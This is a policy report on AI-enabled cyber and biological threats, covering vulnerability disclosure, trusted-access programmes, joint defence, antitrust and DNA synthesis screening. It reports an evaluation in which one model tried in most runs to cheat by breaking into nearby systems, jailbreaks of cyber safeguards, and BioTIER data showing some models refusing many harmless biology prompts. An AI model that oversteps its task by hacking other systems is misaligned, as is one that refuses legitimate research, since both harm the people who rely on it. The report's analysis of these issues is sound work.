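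VulnCheck also raises a fair doubt about the quality of the reports. The maintainers of curl, who had been unimpressed by Mythos Preview in the spring, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service, confirmed six as minor, and had yet to decide on the other nine. Anthropic's dashboard gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%, but that rate covers only findings that the security firms reviewed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the rate also includes duplicates and real flaws that maintainers won't fix. Maintainers therefore can't use it to predict how many unchecked reports will be worth reading.

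Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the usual deadline before Anthropic makes a serious flaw public from 90 days to 30, starting on 1 January 2027. Maintainers who are making progress may get a 14-day extension. A shorter deadline makes some sense because secrecy is worth less if attackers' models can find the same flaw, but Anthropic may end up publishing flaws that overworked volunteers have not fixed. This makes it more important that Anthropic keep its promise to try to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large number of reports.

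### OpenAI's trusted access programmes

OpenAI has generally tried to vet many defenders instead of picking a few. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*. In April, TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Some could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refused fewer security requests. The first aim of OpenAI's action plan, published that month, was "democratizing cyber defense".

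In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, which combines its models with its programming agent, Codex, to help organisations find and fix flaws. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described it as a more open alternative to Mythos, though still carefully controlled.

OpenAI split Daybreak into two tiers in August. Morris explains in *Daybreak Blue and Red Give Defenders New Access to Frontier AI* that Daybreak Blue offers the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for authorised security work. Daybreak Red offers specialised models, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for riskier work such as building exploits. OpenAI also announced that security companies can put these models into their own products and services.

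The new tiers were partly a response to safeguards that hindered defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were seeing high refusal rates from frontier models. In July, commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face's staff analyse a real attack.

Wider access reaches more defenders but makes misuse or account theft more likely. Suppose each approved customer has a 0.1% chance of misusing the model or having an account stolen. The chance of at least one such case is about 5% with 50 customers and over 99% with 5,000. No realistic vetting process will stop all misuse, so a company that approves thousands of customers has to be ready to catch it. This is one reason Anthropic normally requires members of its programme to let it retain their data for monitoring.

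### The delay to GPT-6 Astra

In August several outlets reported that OpenAI was delaying its next model, Astra, because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's documents confirm this, but the company slowed down before it was sure that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was expanding its safety testing and pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet new security controls. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

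By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company had "delayed parts of Astra's development and release" while it strengthened protections. On 3 September, 27 days after the August announcement, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, the first it had rated Critical, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had separately decided to pause some of its training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face intrusion, in which Astra had played no part.

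OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get round its safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other filters and monitors behind the model's own refusals for the roughly one request in twelve that got past them. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into nearby systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs with its safeguards off, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed both tests itself, so the results are less convincing than independent ones would be.

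Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these safeguards could interrupt users' legitimate tasks, including those unrelated to security.

The Astra delay worked differently from Glasswing. It gave OpenAI time to build safeguards, but OpenAI did not say it gave outside defenders months to search their software with Astra first. During the delay, it gave them GPT-5.6-Cyber, a weaker model. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, with Daybreak Blue members to follow. This may not matter much if Astra's safeguards hold, but if they fail, defenders will have had almost no head start with the model that attackers are using.

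### Who gets protected

Under all these programmes, private companies decide who gets the best defensive tools. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists reasons for turning an organisation away, including the laws of the country where it operates, the risk that somebody could force it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Anthropic can also withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

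Each of these rules is defensible, since an unreliable customer could use a defensive tool to attack others. But the company selling the tool also has commercial reasons to favour some customers, and those it refuses have no obvious way to appeal. The US government's role in the highest tier involves a public body, but one that answers to only one country. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent organisation might eventually be better placed to do this work.

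The choice matters less for software that everyone shares. If Glasswing finds a flaw in Linux, the patch protects anyone who installs it, including organisations that Anthropic would never approve for access. This is a good reason to give early access to the makers of widely used software. But giving them access does little for a hospital that can't install the patch or that runs software no one else uses.

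Small operators are the most likely to be left out. Anthropic said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Glasswing then had about 200 members, at most one in a thousand of those. Defense Access is open to far more people, but an organisation must use multi-factor authentication and replace its access keys every seven days. The rules become stricter on 15 December. They protect against stolen accounts, but they also exclude some of the organisations with the weakest security.

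After attacks on US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with technical support and access to Daybreak. It has also committed $1 billion to a wider effort that prioritizes water and electricity systems, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source software, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund for open-source security in August.

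Credits pay for a model to find more flaws and draft more patches, but a small water company may have nobody to test a patch and install it without interrupting the supply. Technical support and security products that do this work automatically are likely to help it more. The Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP warned in a joint report, cited by CyberScoop, that organisations are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who use AI to move faster than defenders can patch.

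### How long a head start lasts

Anthropic could decide when to release Mythos Preview, but not when other companies released similar models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many of AISI's tests that same April, so Anthropic's lead over its closest rival was very short. The short lead did less harm than it might have, because OpenAI also put safeguards on its model. The important date for attackers is when they can get a model of this kind without effective safeguards.

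Open-weight models are the most obvious way for that to happen. If AISI's estimate of how far they lag still holds, the head start from Mythos Preview lasted seven months at most. That is enough time for a maintainer who gets a clear report and can fix the flaw in two weeks, but far too little to clear the thousands of reports that were still open in November.

Holding a model back can still help, because a flaw fixed in May stays fixed when attackers get better models in November, so critics who see little point in it go too far. But better models also keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in seven months, and each new model gives defenders more flaws to fix.

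A longer delay would help only a little at the current pace of repair. Between May and November, maintainers produced about 100 patches a month, and more than 4,000 reports are still open. Paying more people to check reports and write patches would probably do more good than holding the next model back for another month.

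## Joint cyber defence by companies and governments

Extra money for patching helps only if patches and warnings reach the organisations that need them, and no company or agency can manage that alone. A hospital that uses Linux can install a patch but usually depends on somebody else to write it, and it also depends on its suppliers' security. In one ShinyHunters case, a single break-in exposed data belonging to about 200 organisations, and better security on their own networks would probably not have prevented this.

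Information about an attack is also split among different organisations. In July, Hugging Face could see intruders on its servers but did not know who had sent them. OpenAI had records of its agents' behaviour but took about a week to connect those records with the break-in. When an ordinary criminal uses AI in an attack, the AI developer may see the requests, a cloud company may see the servers, and the victim may see the damage. OpenAI noted in its April action plan that attackers already use several models, accounts and platforms, so each company sees only part of what they do.

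Suppose an attacker targets 100 small companies one at a time, and each has a 5% chance of noticing. If the companies don't share what they find, the last is as unprepared as the first. But there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) that at least one of the first 20 notices, and that company could warn the other 80.

Warnings have to go out quickly. In one of the cases Anthropic described, AI agents collected credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. Assuming 40 companies and an even pace, the agents reached a new one every 51 minutes. At that pace, a warning issued an hour after the first theft could have helped nearly all the other companies, but a warning issued a day after it would have come too late for about 28 of the 40.

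### OpenAI's action plan

OpenAI's plan has five parts:

- get powerful security models to vetted defenders, including governments and small operators
- coordinate with governments and other companies
- protect the models themselves from theft, copying and disloyal staff
- monitor how people use the models, and restrict or remove access after misuse
- help ordinary people protect themselves, for instance by asking ChatGPT whether a message is a scam, which OpenAI says they do more than 15 million times a month

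OpenAI can do most of this by itself, but it needs others for coordination. It wants governments to share information about attackers faster and to help decide which sectors and systems most need frontier models. It also suggests that government lead a "real-time coordination hub", through which AI companies and cloud providers could share warnings and deploy urgent protections. AI companies would also exchange signs of abuse through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

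OpenAI accepts that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities can't operate frontier models themselves. It plans to reach them through intermediaries, such as companies that monitor customers' networks, industry organisations and programmes supported by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). This makes sense because one monitoring company can look after many utilities. But DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that CISA was rebuilding after staffing cuts and had given itself a year to review its services.

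The plan also argues against limiting these models to "a very small number of approved partners", which is roughly what Anthropic was doing with Project Glasswing that month. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has a commercial reason to prefer wide access.

### The open letter of August 2026

On 27 August more than 100 organisations backed an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, published by OpenAI. The signatories included the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. They expected AI-enabled attacks to become much more common and sophisticated within months, and made requests of four groups.

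| Group | Main requests | Money | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat cyber defence with the urgency of a live incident; fix the most dangerous weaknesses; buy and build safer software | None mentioned | None, beyond checking that fixes work |
| Security companies and technology partners | Test defences continually against frontier AI; help essential services install tools; share threat information | None mentioned | Organisations protected, speed of containing attacks, whether fixes work |
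| Governments | Coordinate defence and recovery; speed up trusted access; impose costs on attackers | Fund defence, starting with essential services that lack staff or budget; no amount | None |
| Frontier AI companies | Give defenders access, training and hands-on help; make AI agents traceable; share tools and threat assessments | "Significant funding"; no amount | None |

None of the requests has a deadline. Even the measures for security companies have no targets, so the signatories could report progress whether they protected 50 organisations or 50,000. A promise to monitor a certain number of water utilities around the clock by the end of 2027, for instance, would be much easier to check.

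More than 100 organisations with different interests could probably have agreed only on something general, but some of them have made firmer commitments elsewhere. OpenAI's $1 billion for defenders and Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security are specific amounts, so outsiders can ask whether the companies have spent the money and what it achieved.

The letter also contains no promise by AI companies to hold back a dangerous model. The signatories assume that cyber capabilities will spread around the world, and write that this "can be a net positive" because no single company should control the future. Hospitals and utilities could fairly object that AI companies helped create the danger they are now asking others to treat as an emergency. But hospitals and utilities would still need better defences if OpenAI and Anthropic stopped work tomorrow, because open-weight models are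 only months behind.

### The allied agencies' warning

Two months earlier, leaders of six government cybersecurity agencies had issued a similar warning. The agencies belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. In *The AI shift in cyber risk*, dated 22 June 2026, they wrote that they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they added.

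CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* treated this as a forecast that advanced hacking abilities would be broadly available to the public within the year, but the agencies gave no date by which ordinary people or criminals would have such models. CyberScoop also noted that the agencies did not cite secret sources for their conclusion. They may have some, but AISI's published measurements of open-weight models give readers better evidence for a timeline of months.

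The agencies asked business leaders to do five things:

- disconnect systems that don't need to be reachable from outside
- install patches faster
- deal with old systems that their makers no longer support
- limit who can get into critical systems
- prepare for a break-in, including how to contain it and recover

The agencies said that none of this was new. These measures may not be enough, since both Astra models took over AISI's Zero Energy network despite its standard defences, though the network lacked the latest patches and nobody was watching for intruders. The agencies told leaders to assume that break-ins would happen, which makes containment and recovery at least as important as keeping attackers out.

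### What governments have done since

Much of what US agencies have produced since then is advice. In September the FBI published a cyber strategy, and its officials urged organisations to patch continuously rather than once a quarter, starting with the greatest risks, as Starks (2026) reported in *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*. The same week the NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly warned that Chinese AI companies were copying American frontier models by distillation on an industrial scale. Successful copying would shorten cyber defenders' head start.

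Some federal orders predate the warning. On 9 June DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *New CISA directive will reshape how agencies prioritize cyber risks, official says* that CISA would soon direct federal agencies to plan first for the most devastating attacks. A presidential memorandum of 5 June had given agencies 120 days to build partnerships with AI companies for work such as threat intelligence sharing and joint model testing.

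Money has been harder to find. After attacks on water systems in the summer, federal and state lawmakers proposed new funding, according to Teale (2026) in *States, feds scramble to prevent more water cyberattacks*. But the White House has asked for deeper cuts to CISA, as Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reported in October.

MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre and the NCSC's part in the Zero Energy test should give British defenders early knowledge of what the newest models can do.

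### How threat information moves now

Companies already exchange *indicators*, signs of a particular attack such as the internet address it came from or the fingerprint of a malicious file. They share these directly with each other, through membership groups such as the Cyber Threat Alliance, and through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, which each serve one industry. AI companies can also share information through the Frontier Model Forum and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests models. Both rely on companies to share voluntarily.

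In the US, a 2015 law protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust suits, for sharing cyber threat indicators with the government or one another. Its long-term authorization expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended through 2035. Associations of infrastructure operators told Congress that AI had made renewal urgent (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*).

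The dispute has little to do with AI. Roll Call reported that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, is blocking a long-term renewal until it includes an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has a bipartisan bill to extend the law unchanged.

So far the uncertainty seems to have done limited damage. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, told Roll Call he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thought it might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or sharing more. He was also concerned about shortages of staff and money elsewhere in government, which he blamed for CISA sending fewer alerts and for the National Institute of Standards and Technology now adding explanatory detail to only some of the vulnerabilities it catalogues. Small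 organisations rely on this detail to decide which vulnerabilities to fix, and it matters more now because AI is helping people find far more of them.

### An AI threat fusion centre

These channels carry little of what intelligence agencies know. Rebecca Hersman, a researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI who once ran the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, wants the US to create an AI threat fusion centre. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes it as a permanent body where government and AI company staff with security clearances would exchange secret information.

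Suppose an AI company notices several accounts asking unusual questions about one disease, and an intelligence agency knows that a hostile group has been recruiting people who study it. Neither fact means much alone, and the company and the agency have no routine way to combine them. At the centre, the company would report the pattern without sharing records that identify its users, and the agency would explain what to look for.

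Although Mythos prompted the proposal, Hersman would start with biological and other weapons of mass destruction. She argues that cyberattacks are common and that companies already have ways to share information about them, while nothing comparable exists for biological threats. Her centre would therefore do less for cyber defence than OpenAI's real-time hub, which would handle urgent warnings. Two think tanks have made proposals closer to OpenAI's. IAPS's *After Mythos* suggests making the office of the US intelligence director a central point for information about AI risks, partly so that defenders can patch flaws in time. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends a joint system to track break-ins and decide which patches matter most.

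Secrecy would make the fusion centre slow to set up and limit who could use it. Security clearances take a long time, and only US citizens could get them, which would exclude the many foreigners who work at AI companies. Hersman proposes a small group of cleared experts who would also produce less secret versions of their findings for wider use. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* accepts that some intelligence would still be too sensitive to share, because it could reveal how an agency got it.

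Hersman would also bar officials from basing punitive regulation or law enforcement on what companies tell the centre. Without this protection, companies would have a reason not to report their own models' failures. But the ban could be too strict, because officials would need some way to act if a company reported that its model was giving dangerous help and then refused to fix it.

### What would reach a small water utility

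Attackers targeted more than 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota in the last week of July, and utilities in at least a dozen US states reported incidents to the FBI, according to Water Online's *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat*. Jones (2026) reported in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that investigators suspected groups linked to Iran. The campaign shows how exposed these utilities are, whether or not the attackers used AI.

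A hypothetical utility serving a town of 4,000 people has six employees, none of them a security specialist. Its pumps depend on an old controller that its manufacturer no longer updates.

| Measure | Would it reach this utility? | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted access to a frontier model | Only through a security company or another intermediary | OpenAI's credits could cover some of it |
| The Five Eyes agencies' advice | Yes, but somebody has to carry it out | The utility |
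| Shared threat information | Yes, if a monitoring company or industry group turns it into instructions | Mostly the companies and members that share it |
| Free monitoring from the Water Watch Center | Yes, if the utility signs up and there is capacity | Donors |
| A threat fusion centre | Not directly; its findings would have to pass through others | Government and AI companies |
| New public funding | Only if lawmakers approve it | Taxpayers |

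The Water Watch Center is the closest example of this kind of joint defence. The National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers, launched it in August to pay security firms to advise rural utilities and monitor them for intruders. By late November it was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (Teale, 2026) reported that more than 100 systems had contacted the center.

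That is a good start for a new charity, but the attackers targeted more than 30 systems in a single state in one week. The charity's funding is also insecure. Geller (2026) reports in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* that DEF CON Franklin was looking for philanthropic grants, and that its founder thought the federal government would eventually have to step in. The founder is probably right, because utilities need monitoring every year and small towns have few people to share the cost. If monitoring cost a hypothetical $40,000 a year, each resident would pay $10 in a town of 4,000 and ten cents in a city of 400,000.

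*The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion article by Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, also calls for federal support, with stronger defences for large utilities and hands-on help for small ones. This division is sensible, since a small utility may have nobody with time to meet a standard that a large one could hire people to follow.

An AI model can't install a patch for the utility's old controller because none exists. The August letter recommends *compensating controls*, which make a flaw harder to reach or less damaging without removing it. The utility could take the controller off the internet. If an engineer needs remote access, the utility could require a strong login and allow commands from only one or two computers. A monitoring company could watch for unusual commands, and somebody should check that the controls work, since one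 forgotten connection can undo them.

The staff should also practise running the pumps by hand. Cyberattacks have forced dozens of US water utilities to take systems offline, operate manually or suspend services such as billing, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026). Manual operation is tiring, and six employees can't keep it up indefinitely, but it could keep water flowing while someone repairs the computers. The lasting solution is to install a new controller, which depends more on funding than on AI.

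### Competition law

Antitrust law bars rival companies from making agreements that harm customers, such as agreements to fix prices or limit what they sell. In April, Omeed Assefi, then running the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said he wanted America to be "a giant" in AI but also wanted to make sure that companies weren't breaking the rules on sharing information and collaborating (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

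Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may deter AI companies from cooperating on safety even when cooperation is clearly beneficial. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), he adds that policymakers already have the tools to reassure companies. Hersman cites as a precedent a 2014 statement in which the US antitrust authorities explained that companies could share cyber threat information if they did it properly. She also suggests that companies send anonymised data to the fusion centre instead of directly to one another.

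The legal risk depends on what the companies share. The internet address behind an attack is a standard indicator, so the 2015 law should cover it as long as the law remains in force. Coverage is less certain for information about attempts to copy a model. Daniel believes the law's definitions could be read to cover much of what AI companies need, but would like Congress to add distillation explicitly. Discussing plans to delay or slow down new models is much riskier, because customers could lose something they would otherwise have got.

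A lawsuit filed on 18 September concerns that last kind of discussion. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which they say makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent other subscribers across the US. Much of the case rests on the events of 12 September, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that day urging the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in agreement the same day.

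The plaintiffs will have to convince a court that the companies made a deal, because publicly agreeing with an essay may not count as one. They accept that each company is free to slow down on its own, and they don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

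Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the US government to mediate talks between the companies, or "at least enable" them, with a narrow antitrust waiver. Anthropic has also said it would expect to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Lawfare described this as a market leader offering to halt its most lucrative products on condition that its competitors follow.

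Rival companies may need a waiver to agree to slow down, but joint cyber defence can go ahead without one. Companies can warn each other about a stolen password or a criminal's servers without discussing when they will release their next models. However, cautious lawyers may see a lawsuit about "coordination" and advise against both kinds of cooperation. Renewing the 2015 law for ten years and updating its definitions would address most of that worry, and would be a much smaller step than allowing a slowdown agreement.

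### Distrust between companies and governments

Legal protection won't make companies share information if they expect the government to use it against them. In June, Amazon told US officials about a jailbreak that could expose the hacking abilities of Claude Fable 5. The government then gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable and Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Adam Gleave, who heads the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios that "things feel very ad hoc".

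If the government believed the jailbreak was serious, it had a reason to act quickly. Anthropic disputed that it was serious, calling it a narrow method that did not work on most requests. Either way, AI companies learned that reporting a weakness can lead to a shutdown within hours. A company now has a stronger reason to hide its own weaknesses, though it might still report a rival's. Hersman blames the lack of any standard process and thinks the government's apparently arbitrary use of its powers has damaged trust.

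Anthropic had refused to let the military use its AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon said in response that it would designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*. A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The government is therefore treating Anthropic as a security risk while relying on it to help protect critical systems.

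Governments also have reason to distrust the companies. Google waited months to disclose that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. In September, Anthropic declined to give AISI its latest model for testing, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The same report says the Trump administration has refused to publish its AI security framework, so outsiders can't judge what it expects of developers.

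Cooperation has continued despite all this, as in the tests of Mythos on classified systems and the deal that ended the June restrictions. But those arrangements depend on a few senior people agreeing each time, which is too slow for warnings about an attack in progress.

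## Layers of defence against biological attack

A water utility that hears about a cyberattack in time can disconnect a machine or install a patch, and a software company can send a fix to millions of computers at almost no cost. But protecting people from a new disease takes longer. Scientists have to develop a vaccine and test it on volunteers, then manufacturers have to produce it and health workers have to give it to people one at a time while the disease spreads. Early knowledge also helps less than it does with software. People remain vulnerable to H5N1 bird flu even though doctors have long known that they have almost no immunity to it.

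OpenAI's June 2026 plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, points out that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. Attackers need these too, and each gives somebody a chance to stop an attack. Most proposals therefore combine several barriers, none of which has to be perfect.

A series of barriers can be weaker than their individual success rates suggest. Suppose each of three barriers stops 73 out of 100 attackers. If the barriers worked independently, only about two attackers would get past all three (0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27 is about 2%). But suppose the 100 are 90 novices, whom each barrier stops 80% of the time, and 10 experts, whom each barrier stops 10% of the time. Each barrier alone would still stop 73 of the 100, but about eight would get past all three, and seven of those eight would be experts. Adding more barriers of the same kind would stop few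 of those experts.

### What AI models refuse to answer

The first layer of defence combines the AI model's own safeguards with vetted access to less restricted versions. Safeguards that are too loose help attackers, but overly strict ones obstruct scientists working on vaccines.

SecureBio built a test called BioTIER to measure both kinds of error. In *BioTIER* (2026), Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues explain that 15 experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts and sorted them into three tiers:

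| Tier | Prompts | What it covers | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A very narrow set of the most dangerous topics | Almost nobody |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Research methods with real uses and notable potential for misuse | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, and basic or well-known facts about risky subjects | Everyone |

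The study tested each prompt ten times on each of 52 models from ten developers. It scored each model on the share of the 398 prompts in the two riskier tiers that it refused, and on the share of the 144 Related Biology prompts that it answered.

The refusal scores ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. The most cautious model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered only 76.3% of the harmless questions, the lowest share of any model, while most models answered more than 98%. All eight models that refused over 90% of the risky prompts were Anthropic's, and each answered fewer than 90% of the harmless ones. The two strictest models wrongly refused mostly questions close to the boundary between harmless and risky, so they would rarely have refused a student asking about ordinary cell biology.

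The refusal score treats the two riskier tiers alike, although verified researchers have good reason to ask the questions in the middle one. A model that refused every Catastrophe Avoidance prompt and answered every middle-tier prompt would score 63%. Another model could get the same score by refusing middle-tier prompts and answering many Catastrophe Avoidance ones. A middling score alone therefore doesn't show whether a model refuses the most dangerous prompts.

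BioTIER also uses direct questions that don't try to trick the model, so it measures normal behaviour and not how well the safeguards resist a determined user. OpenAI tests that resistance separately by offering up to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT's biology safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). BioTIER does not check whether answers are correct either, so a weak model that confidently gives useless advice counts as having answered.

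### Safeguards that change after release

Developers often adjust their filters after a model's launch. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May and again on 2 July, and SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. This table combines their results with those in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026):

| Model | Dates | Risky prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
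|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% → 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% → 52.3% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% → 68.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% → 95.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% → about 80% | Rose slightly, within 97–99% |
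| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | About 99% throughout | 37.3% → 56.7% |

Gemini's improvement seems to have come from a new or stricter filter around the model, because almost all its refusals in July came from a filter and none had in May. Encouragingly, it became much safer with almost no increase in refusals of harmless questions, but it still answered about a quarter of the risky prompts. Refusals of harmless questions may become a problem mainly when a developer tries to block nearly every risky prompt.

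Claude Opus 5.5 is an example of that drawback. In late October it refused about 90 of the 144 harmless prompts, and a week later about 62, while still refusing nearly every risky one. Anthropic could evidently remove many false alarms without letting more dangerous requests through. It probably has further to go, since 62 is still a lot.

GPT-5.5 became more permissive over the summer. OpenAI may have meant to help legitimate researchers, but BioTIER can't show whether the change helped them, because GPT-5.5 already answered nearly all the harmless prompts in May. A safety document from a model's launch can be out of date within weeks, so outsiders have good reason to keep testing.

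### What strict models can't prevent

One company's refusals do little good if another company's model answers the same prompt. The lowest-scoring model in BioTIER, an older open-weight one, answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts. The best open-weight model refused 47.1% of them, and users can remove such a model's safeguards. However, weaker models tend to give worse advice, and bad advice was a large part of why novices failed in Active Site's trial. So it makes sense for developers to put the strictest safeguards on the strongest models, as Anthropic does, but this protects the public only until open-weight models catch up.

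Marshall and colleagues also found a subject, which they chose not to name, on which most of the 52 models answered every question. Questions on this subject made up more than 40% of the risky prompts that the four most cautious models answered. Developers can close a gap like this quickly once they know about it, but they might never have found it by testing only their own models.

Many specialised biological design tools have no such safeguards. The US government's July 2026 policy on high-risk research doesn't generally prohibit purely computational work, and its November policy on DNA orders places duties on suppliers and their customers, not on the developers of design tools or AI models, as the Congressional Research Service explains.

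Vetted access is the obvious answer for BioTIER's middle tier, since refusing everyone hurts research and answering everyone helps attackers. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, to approved organisations. Owens (2026) reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that Anthropic keeps protein design and other research biology out of general access in its most capable model. But vetting establishes a person's identity and employer more easily than their intentions. Several of the five users Anthropic banned appeared to be working scientists at credible institutions, and they might well have passed a credentials check.

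### Checking orders for DNA

Even someone with perfect advice from a model would need physical DNA for many projects. Most laboratories order it from a company, and *synthesis screening* is the company's check of the order and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with sequences from known dangerous organisms and toxins. Staff also check that the customer is a real person or institution with a plausible reason for the order.

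*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces nucleic acid screening back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from chemicals. In the mid-2000s, private groups developed screening software for gene synthesis companies to use voluntarily. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, later agreed on a common screening procedure for its members. Screening costs money, so companies that skip it can undercut those that don't.

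On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 screening framework with a stricter policy. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, outlines the main duties in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and says the policy will take full effect in October 2027. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) adds that the health department will publish the list of approved suppliers.

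| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Set standards, test the screening services and maintain the list of dangerous sequences |
| Screening services | Check orders and report flagged ones to authorities such as the FBI |
| Suppliers | Verify customers, send orders to an approved screening service, report unresolved concerns and keep records for at least eight years |
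| Laboratories with federal life sciences funding | Buy only from approved suppliers |

The policy also covers new benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. These machines must not run any job that an approved screening service hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to make sure their staff comply.

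This is an improvement, mainly because someone other than the supplier will test whether screening works. Under the old framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own screening.

### Who the new rule leaves out

The US requirement applies only to people and organisations that take federal money for life sciences research. A private company, laboratory or individual without that funding can still buy from a supplier that doesn't screen. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A lone attacker is unlikely to have a federal grant, so the rule protects against one mainly if suppliers also screen customers it doesn't cover.

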